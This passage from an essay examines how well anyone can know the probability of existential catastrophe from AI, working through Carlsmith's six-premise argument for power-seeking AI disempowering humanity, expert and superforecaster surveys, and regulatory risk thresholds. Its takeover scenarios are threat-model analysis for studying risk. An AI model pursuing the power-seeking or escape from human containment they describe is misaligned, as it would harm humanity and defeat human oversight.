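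*Finding Closure for Safety* agrees that this simple kind of safety carries over from premises to conclusion, but denies that it is a plausible condition on knowledge. Even the lucky guess at 17 times 23 would be safe in this sense.

In *Epistemic Closure Under Deductive Inference*, Sharon and Spectre argued that Williamson's position has a consequence that is very hard to accept. They adapted an example from the philosophers John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. According to quantum physics, there is a minute chance that a marble dropped indoors will pass straight through the floor. If people know anything about the future, they presumably know that a particular marble won't do this. But if someone drops enough marbles, at least one probably will. Suppose that none does. By Williamson's principle, a person who reasoned about each marble in turn could have known in advance that none would,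 while also knowing that this was unlikely.

Sharon and Spectre then imagined a lottery in which each ticket is matched to a marble, and a ticket wins if its marble passes through the floor. Williamson has said that people do not know that their tickets will lose in an ordinary lottery, but he told Sharon and Spectre in conversation that his theory implies that they can know this in the marble lottery. There is also a practical difficulty if someone should do something only if no marble goes through the floor. Knowing that none will seems to be a reason to do it, but knowing the chances seems to be a reason not to.

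Carlsmith's argument has six premises instead of billions, so the dispute over Williamson's principle matters less here. If each range has a 1 percent probability of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong cannot exceed 6 percent, whether or not the errors are connected. The product can also stay within its range when one of the premises does not. If the probability of the third premise were 90 percent instead of 40, and the other five figures were right, the product would be 11.6 percent, still below the top of its range, 12.7 percent. Someone who rejects Williamson's principle could therefore accept this deduction, provided that the six ranges were secure.

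The deduction may be too cautious, because it allows for all six figures being 10 points too high, or all 10 points too low. If the errors were unrelated, this might not be a close possibility, and Carlsmith could know a narrower range for the product than he could deduce. But his errors may well be related. He noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and that this could distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. Such a distortion could raise all six figures together.

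### Five thousand simulated estimates

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* treats uncertainty about the premises differently. The essay was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if advanced AI is invented. It follows Carlsmith's structure but estimates a different outcome. It assumes someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), sets no deadline, and counts only catastrophes caused by out-of-control AGI, not those caused by people deliberately using it to do harm.

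The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The product of their average answers to the six questions was 18.7 percent. When asked directly for the overall risk, they gave an average of 23.2 percent.

The author sampled individual answers instead of multiplying averages, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3 percent, and around 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. The author also took the geometric mean of the odds by multiplying all 5,000 together and taking the 5,000th root, which converted to a probability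 of 1.6 percent.

A single low answer can make the product low, because high answers cannot make up for it. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and even a sixth answer of 100 percent would not raise that. The author concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent, and that people who multiply their best guesses overlook this.

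It does not follow that anyone should expect a catastrophe with a probability of only 1.6 percent. Consider a simpler argument with two steps, where half the respondents give each step 10 percent and the other half give it 90 percent. Random combinations produce four equally common results, 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Three of the four are below 10 percent, and their geometric mean, taken on the odds, is 12.5 percent. But if these are four equally likely hypotheses about a chance, then under Lewis's rule one's credence in the outcome should be their ordinary average,

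(1 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4 = 25 percent.

This equals the product of the average answers, 50 percent times 50 percent. The same holds for any number of steps when the answers are drawn independently, so the ordinary average of the essay's simulations should be close to 18.7 percent. The author put that average at "perhaps around 15%" and acknowledged that a few very dangerous worlds keep it well above 1.6 percent.

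Some forecasters prefer to combine the judgments of equally well-informed people on the same question by taking the geometric mean of their odds, partly because this treats 1 percent and 99 percent symmetrically. The method is less suited to the 5,000 simulated products, because many of them combine one respondent's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next, and possibly nobody held the resulting view.

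It is also unclear what it means to live in a "low-risk world". The survey answers differ because people disagree about how probable each step is, but this disagreement does not show that there are several possible worlds with different chances of catastrophe. Even if there are, the chance could be small in most of them and the overall risk still large. The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth was probably close to zero all along, but that was no reason to lower NASA's figure of 3.1 percent. Similarly, someone could accept that the chance of an AI catastrophe is probably below 3 percent and still give catastrophe a credence of 18.7 percent.

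A claim that something is more likely than not also needs a margin for error. In the essay's main simulation, about 51 percent of the results were below 3 percent, a bare majority. The share fell to between 35 and 40 percent when the simulation used only the answers of the self-described experts, or the adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. The essay's own checks therefore don't support its headline claim that a low-risk world is more likely than not, although they do support the tendency of low answers to dominate.

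The author admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", meaning it can fail if answers to different questions are related. In the two-step example, suppose half the people give 10 percent to both steps and the other half give 90 percent to both. Their results are 1 and 81 percent, so the average rises from 25 to 41 percent. Such a correlation could help explain why the respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2 percent when the product of their average answers was 18.7 percent, though people may simply think differently about a whole argument than about its parts.

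The essay's practical advice is easier to defend than its headline claim. If experts disagree strongly about one step, resolving that disagreement could change the overall estimate substantially. Self-described experts gave an average probability of 76 percent for the step in which an AGI gains enough power to disempower humanity, compared with 57 percent among all respondents. The author thought that studying whether people could contain such a system would reveal more about the overall risk than studying any other step.

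### Does dividing an argument into steps lower the total?

A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that a 5 percent risk means being about 95 percent confident that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Some critics blame low estimates like this on the use of many premises, a problem they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith credits the name to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

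Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but people may find it hard to estimate them that way. Someone who imagines a world where AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage should also imagine that earlier safeguards failed and that governments did not react in time. If they keep picturing a world much like today's, their figures for the later steps will be too low. If Carlsmith had underestimated the third, fourth and fifth premises by 15 percentage points each, correcting them would raise the total from 5.1 to 12.0 percent.

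People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent cannot assign more than 53 percent to the conclusion of a six-step argument, however strong the evidence for each step. The same reluctance can raise the estimate of catastrophe if the argument instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to remain safe. Giving each of them 90 percent makes the probability of safety 53 percent and the probability of catastrophe 47 percent. Some reviewers raised a similar concern about Carlsmith's framing, since he listed what must happen for a catastrophe to occur and not what people must achieve to be safe.

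Carlsmith replied, including in the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true, so he did not think people should stop dividing claims. As a check, he restated his argument with three premises, assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. He also restated it in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95 percent.

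This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Carlsmith had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would be to ask one group for six probabilities, a similar group for three, and another for the total alone. Any difference between the resulting totals would show how much the framing affected the answers, but not which framing was right.

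Critics also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity when there is no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith agreed, and described his total as a lower bound on the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. It omits even more of the risk from AI in general, because it excludes cases in which people use AI to seize power or do harm.

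### Which rough claims survive

Suppose again that Carlsmith's six figures were right and that he could judge each to within 10 points. He could then place the probability of a catastrophe by the route he described between 1.6 and 12.7 percent, so he could know that it was above 1 percent, or that it was between 1 and 15 percent. He could not deduce that it was above 2 percent, that it was below 10 percent, or that it was within a factor of 2 of his own estimate of 5.1 percent. With a margin of 5 points on each premise, the range would narrow to between 3.0 and 8.4 percent, and he could know all of these claims. Even with a margin of 2 points, he would not know that the total was exactly 5.1 percent.

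Carlsmith's estimate covers only one route to AI catastrophe, so only its lower limits apply to the risk from all routes combined. If the risk by his route is above 1 percent, the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by any route by 2070 is also above 1 percent. But if the risk by his route is below 15 percent, the total could still be above 15 percent.

These results depend on the figures being right as well as on the margins. Suppose the probability that a large failure would spread to nearly all of humanity were 25 percent instead of 40. With a fixed margin of 10 points, Carlsmith could know at most that it was between 15 and 35 percent. The lowest product of the six ranges would fall to 0.8 percent, so he could no longer know from them that the risk was above 1 percent.

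The 10-point margin was only a supposition, but Carlsmith supplied one piece of evidence for it. He reported that his central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Unlike his 2022 revision, this variation did not require new evidence, which suggests he could easily have reached a different figure from the same evidence. The top of that range is 10 times the bottom, compared with about 8 times when each of the six premises has a 10-point margin. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

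Steadier answers would not be enough, since a person can give the same wrong figure every day. If Hofmann and Kohl are right about what it takes to know something from a measurement, Carlsmith would need to know how far off his judgments of this kind tend to be. He could learn some of this by scoring similar forecasts with earlier deadlines, such as whether AI systems will cause a certain amount of damage within two years. His first premise may turn out true or false long before 2070, but a single result could hardly show whether 65 percent was a better figure than 55 or 75. No comparable record exists for how far a trillion-dollar failure would spread, although that is one of the two premises on which a 10-point error matters most.

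## The spread of expert estimates of extinction from AI

Carlsmith's reviewers had all read the same report and still disagreed widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could narrow this kind of disagreement.

### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

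The organisers could not reward participants for being right about extinction by 2100, so they rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts. This assumes that people who work hard on a question get closer to the right answer, so the best way to predict other people's answers is to look for the right answer oneself. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that more work brings anyone closer to the truth about extinction from AI. They add that participants in any future tournament could simply start from the medians the institute has published.

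They give these results for extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25 percent or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter gave 12 percent or more.

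### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute first gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for their estimates as "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The median for AI was 600,000 times lower than in the first survey.

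The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, people's tendency to give answers close to a number they have just seen. The percentage format may also have raised the first answers, because people rarely use percentages for anything below 1 percent. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The institute could separate the two effects by presenting the same examples as percentages.

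Suppose that the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 really is 2 percent, and that someone answers 2 percent but would have answered 1 in 30 million on the other form. They do not know that the risk is exactly 2 percent, or even that it is between 1 and 3 percent, since on the other form they would have given a range far below that. They could know only claims that fit both answers, e.g., that the risk is below 10 percent.

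A much smaller shift would equally undermine a claim to know the risk. Someone who says 20 percent but could as easily have said 2 percent on the same evidence doesn't know that the risk is even roughly 20 percent.

The institute did not try the odds format on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how much it would have changed their answers. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected experts to be less susceptible because most had already thought about the subject. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an answer by a factor of 600.

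Another of titotal's explanations, which may apply to experts too, is that people wrongly treat knowing little about an event as a reason not to give it a very low probability. In titotal's example, an imaginary friend called Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 percent chance of a major eruption in the next 50 years because he thinks a lower number would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is too high by a factor of 700.

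### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has asked much larger numbers of AI researchers about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. One question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The question set no deadline and covered more than extinction, so these figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's.

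AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it asks about the same subject in several ways because it has found that answers depend on the wording. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave more than a 10 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. When AI Impacts asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. The central figure was 5 percent both when the extinction question was limited to the next 100 years and when it had no time limit. The respondents may have thought that almost all the risk falls within a century, or they may have given a conventional small number both times.

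These effects are far smaller than the one among college graduates, but AI Impacts did not ask researchers for odds. Wording had a much larger effect on the dates researchers gave. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), median forecasts of when AI would reach human level differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about "high-level machine intelligence" or the full automation of labour.

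AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports that the 1,489 answers had a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median had doubled, but this may reflect only a small change of opinion. If 51 percent of respondents answer 5 percent or less and the rest answer 10 percent or more, the median is 5 percent. If 2 percent of respondents then move from 5 percent to 10 percent, the median becomes 10 percent, but the mean rises by only 0.1 points.

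Only about a tenth of the people contacted for the 2024 survey responded, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the 2023 question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, and the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent.

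### Equally careful people who disagree

Two people can give different figures even if neither could easily have given the other's. One may even know the risk roughly while the other does not.

Suppose that the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 looks like 3 percent to Ana and 0.38 percent to Ben, the two medians from the tournament. They are equally careful, and each has a margin for error of a factor of 2. We can apply Williamson's model of a margin that grows with the error, using factors because the probabilities are small. If an estimate is exactly right, values within a factor of 2 of it remain open. If it is wrong by some factor, values within twice that factor remain open. Ana and Ben can then know at most that the risk lies in these ranges:

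| True risk | Ana (estimate 3%) | Ben (estimate 0.38%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5–6% | 0.02–6% |
| 0.38% | 0.19–47% | 0.19–0.76% |

If the risk is 3 percent, Ana can know that it is between 1 and 10 percent, but Ben can't. His estimate is too low by a factor of about 8, so he has to leave open anything within a factor of about 16. If the risk is 0.38 percent, Ben has the rough knowledge instead.

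Neither Ana nor Ben can tell which of them is better placed. Suppose again that the risk is 3 percent. For all Ana knows, it is 5 percent, and if it were, her open range would extend down to 0.9 percent. So she knows that the risk is between 1 and 10 percent, but does not know that she knows it. Ben wrongly believes that the risk is between 0.1 and 1 percent. He cannot rule out that his estimate is exactly right, in which case he would know that the risk is in that range.

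The model also implies that Ana knows Ben is wrong, since 0.38 percent is outside her range. This is hard to accept if she has no reason to trust her own judgment over his. Perhaps his answer should make her think her margin is wider than a factor of 2. With a factor of 10, she would have to leave open everything from 0.3 to 30 percent, including Ben's figure, even if her estimate were exactly right.

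Whether the disagreement suggests a wider margin depends on how easily Ana could have reached Ben's conclusion. If they used the same evidence and a similar method, as NASA and ESA did for the asteroid, the gap between their estimates gives some indication of how far off that method can be. The disagreements between the tournament's participants seem to have been more stable. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later study in which the institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the study traced many of their disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. A superforecaster with a settled view that the world changes slowly could not easily have said 12 percent. In that case, the disagreement shows that somebody is badly wrong, but it doesn't show that everybody's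 estimate is unstable.

People who take their figure from an expert are in a worse position. A minister who happens to consult Ana could easily have consulted Ben instead. Even if Ana knows that the risk is between 1 and 10 percent, a minister who repeats her estimate does not know it, unless the minister had a good reason to choose her.

Close agreement between estimates would not show that their margin for error is narrow either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a much narrower spread than among human experts. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so if that text is misleading about the risk, the models can all be wrong together.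 People can copy one another too, and titotal describes how one prominent person's guess of 5 percent could become the moderate position in a community.

### Checking the tournament's shorter forecasts

A forecaster's record might show whether to believe Ana or Ben. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analysed the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

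Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI systems, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

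This is only weak evidence that the superforecasters' figure for extinction was too low as well. The four questions cover the same few years of progress, so they are hardly independent, and they concern how fast AI improves rather than what it would do to people. Across all the resolved questions, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far provides little evidence about whose long-range estimates to trust.

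On the short-range questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters of AI risk may share the same biases, which averaging would not remove.

### Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI

The institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts, which were mostly about AI's progress and effects, came from the experts' uncertainty about their own answers and about half from their disagreements with one another. This uncertainty is not a margin for error on a probability, because someone unsure whether AI will solve a famous mathematical problem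 in 2030 or 2045 may still be confident of the probability that it will do so by 2040.

The LEAP panel's figures also need careful reading, because people may answer differently when asked to predict the panel's later judgment than when asked what will happen. The institute had to revise its account of one question of the first kind after publishing *Introducing LEAP*.

In May and June 2026 the panel gave forecasts of a catastrophe smaller than extinction, in which AI causes more than 10 percent of the people alive to die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median expert's figures for two different speeds of progress up to 2030:

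| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

Such forecasts can help explain a disagreement. Suppose two people accept both figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance should put the overall risk at (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 10) = 2.8 percent. Someone who gives it an 80 percent chance should put the risk at 8.4 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of 3 although they agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. By the end of 2030 they will know which kind occurred, and their estimates should converge.

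Panellists have revised their opinions of AI gradually. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 and nine months later. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer. The scale is coarse, however, and one level can be the difference between a technology of the decade and a technology of the century.

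### No reference class, no theory, no record

Narayanan and Kapoor think these exercises cannot produce a figure fit for policy. They argue that none of the three ways they know of for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. There are always several possible classes, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

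A forecaster could instead deduce the probability from a theory. In one Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes says the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of six busts for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a theory of AI development nearly as dependable as his.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They also use physics and data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. They can combine records and theory in this way because an impact is a purely physical event.

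Even for asteroids, the chance of an impact can be estimated more reliably than the chance of extinction. As titotal notes, people might deflect the asteroid, and nobody can reliably estimate whether they would succeed. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that one can at least calculate the chance of an impact assuming nobody intervenes. There is no comparable baseline for AI, because people create the danger and try to make AI controllable as a normal part of making it useful.

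Even a lot of data would not be enough without a sound theory. In an example from titotal, researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a clear mathematical pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But this extends the pattern seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and if it curved slightly downward over that range, the chance would be at least 1,000 times smaller.

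Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record does not make up for the lack of a reference class or a theory. Success at predicting elections does not show skill at predicting an event so unlike an election, they say, and extinction forecasts take too long to check. They also support this argument with their thought experiment about the forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 percent. They suspect that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it.

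### Replies in defence of numbers

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament's report, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor after moving to the forecasting website Metaculus. She argued that people will make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" mean very different things to different people. Numbers also let people record how new evidence changes their minds. In the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus's forecast of an invasion by the end of that year rose from 34 to 45 and then 70 percent, while some commentators still predicted there would be none.

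The Ukraine forecast shows that a forecast can be useful even without close precedents. However, events settled the question within months, an advantage that forecasts of extinction lack.

Hickman also imagined someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, which they think has a 1 percent chance of happening. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The slip supports her case in a way, because nobody would have noticed it if the person had said only "negligible", "more worrying" and "unlikely". Checking numbers for consistency can expose such errors, although consistent numbers may still be wrong.

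Another reply is that refusing to give a number leaves decisions resting on unstated ones. A government takes some view of the danger whether it lets companies keep developing AI or stops them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a comparison of two probabilities. They recommend policies that would make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

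This reply shows that governments must make judgments about probability, but not that they need an exact figure. Needing a number also does not make anyone good at estimating it. titotal, discussing a well-known defence of "made-up statistics", accepts that someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than ten people and less than a trillion. Guessing 40 million may be useful, but it does not narrow that range.

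### Which claims the argument defeats

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what a forecaster can justify to a sceptic, but a forecaster may know something without being able to justify it in that way. If the risk is 3 percent, she may know that it is between 1 and 10 percent and still be unable to persuade the sceptic. This hardly matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's purposes, since they hold that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

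We can turn their argument into one about knowledge by asking what would keep a forecaster's estimate close to the truth. Accident records do this for an insurer, and physics does it for an astronomer. If nothing comparable guides estimates of extinction from AI, then a forecaster who says 20 percent when the risk is 20 percent is right by luck and doesn't know the figure. The forecaster wouldn't even know that the risk is between 15 and 25 percent, because with so little guidance they could easily have settled on 5 or 40 percent.

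The argument still allows some rough claims, because evidence can rule out extreme values without establishing a specific number. What researchers know about present AI systems and how companies use them may be enough to show that extinction by 2100 is neither certain nor as unlikely as one in a trillion. But a range that wide is of little help to policymakers.

An expert may be able to know that a risk is above or below a threshold, depending on where the threshold is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He could know this only if the risk were above 10 percent by more than his margin for error. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected in Scripps News' *How AI could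 trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Humanity's survival until 2036 would not prove Hubinger's estimate wrong.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a weaker claim the same month. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are consistent if he meant only that the evidence does not rule out 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not refute that claim, and it applies equally to anyone who claims to know that the risk is below 1 percent. They wrote that even the superforecasters' figures might be vast overestimates and that "we just can't know for sure". If so, they also cannot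 know that the figures are not too low.

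## Risk limits and ratings of "low" risk: knowing that a risk is above or below a line

A one-sided claim such as Hubinger's allows any amount of error in one direction, so someone may know it even if their margin for error is too wide for them to know that the risk lies in any narrow band.

Suppose an analyst correctly estimates a risk at 5 percent, with a margin for error of a factor of 10, so the margin runs from 0.5 to 50 percent. The analyst can know that the risk is above 0.1 percent, because every value in the margin is. They can't know that it is above 1 percent, even though it is, because the margin includes values below 1 percent. Similarly, they can know that it is below 60 percent but not that it is below 20 percent.

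If the true risk is r and the margin for error is a factor of m, a person can know that the risk is above a line L only if r > mL, and below it only if r < L/m. A rough claim that the risk lies within a band has to meet the first condition at the bottom of the band and the second at the top, so the top must be at least m² times the bottom. With a margin of a factor of 10, the top must be at least 100 times the bottom, as in a band from 0.5 to 50 percent.

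The estimate doesn't have to be exactly right. If the margin grows with the error, and the estimate of 5 percent is twice the true risk, the analyst can't rule out values within a factor of 20 of the estimate. The lowest of these is 0.25 percent, so they still know that the risk is above 0.1 percent. They no longer know this once the estimate is wrong by a factor of 5.

### From "exactly 20 percent" to "not zero"

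Now suppose that the true risk is 20 percent and that somebody estimates it correctly. Each claim in the following table entails the ones below it:

| Claim about the risk | Widest margin with which the person could know it |
|---|---|
| Exactly 20 percent | No margin at all |
| Between 18 and 22 percent | A factor of 1.1 |
| Roughly 20 percent (15 to 25) | A factor of 1.25 |
| Between 10 and 40 percent | A factor of 2 |
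| At least 5 percent | A factor of 4 |
| At least 1 percent | A factor of 20 |
| At least 0.1 percent | A factor of 200 |
| At least one in a million | A factor of 200,000 |
| Not zero | Any factor |

The last row makes it look easier than it is to know that a risk is not zero. Dividing a positive number by a factor never gives zero, so anyone who measures the margin as a factor assumes that the risk could not easily have been zero. The viewer of the unmarked clock can't assume this. When the hand was at position 8, the evidential probability that it had reached 10 was 20 percent, but for all the viewer knew, that probability was zero. The viewer could know that it was not zero only when the hand was at position 10 or later, where the probability was at least 60 percent.

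On Williamson's definition, a catastrophe has an evidential probability of zero for anyone who knows that it won't happen. So to know that the probability isn't zero, people must know that they lack this knowledge. Someone who has looked for a proof that AI cannot cause extinction, and found none, can probably know that they lack it. It is harder to know that the *chance* isn't zero, as asteroid 2024 YR4 illustrates.

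### Numerical limits on risk

Many safety regulators set lines of this kind. In UK nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives these limits as one example of a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. The paper doesn't discuss margins for error, but having two lines suits an assessor whose estimates have such a margin.

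Suppose the assessor's margin is a factor of 10. If 1 in 10,000 were the only line, they could not tell which side of it a risk was on if the risk was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. In nearly all such cases, they can still tell which side of the second line the risk is on. If the risk is at most 1 in 100,000, they can know that it isn't unacceptable. If it is at least 1 in 100,000, they can know that it is too high to be broadly acceptable. Many industries require operators whose risk falls between two such lines to keep reducing it until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the assessor doesn't need to know where between the lines it falls.

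With a single limit, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the margin for error is a factor of 10. A developer who has to show that a risk is below the limit can do so only if it is below 1 in 100,000. A regulator who has to show that the risk is above the limit can do so only if it is above 1 in 1,000. If the risk is between those two values, neither can prove their case, so whoever has the burden of proof will lose.

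Koessler and colleagues left the level of any limit for AI to public discussion and called regulators the most legitimate people to set it. They saw an advantage in setting the limit before the risk is measured, because a company that already has a measurement has an incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. But a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggested having different people estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. The margins of error then multiply, as they do with Carlsmith's premises, so a factor of 1.5 on each of five steps could become a factor of 7.6 on the total.

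Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues thought that risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. They recommended using the limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which specify what an AI system must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. Testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by risk or by capability. The European Union's AI Act instead uses a threshold based on computing power, classing general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if training them took more than 10²⁵ operations.

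Anthropic still relied on capability thresholds two years later. Its *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, assesses the model against several of them. One is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. One of the tests for this involves planning how to obtain a dangerous virus. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable, and Opus 5 scored 0.802. A second run could presumably have given 0.798, so the score is weak evidence of which side of the line the model is on.

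Little depended on this, though, because Anthropic conceded that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold and applied the safeguards as if Opus 5 had passed. A developer that does this needs to know that its safeguards work, but not that the model is below the line.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

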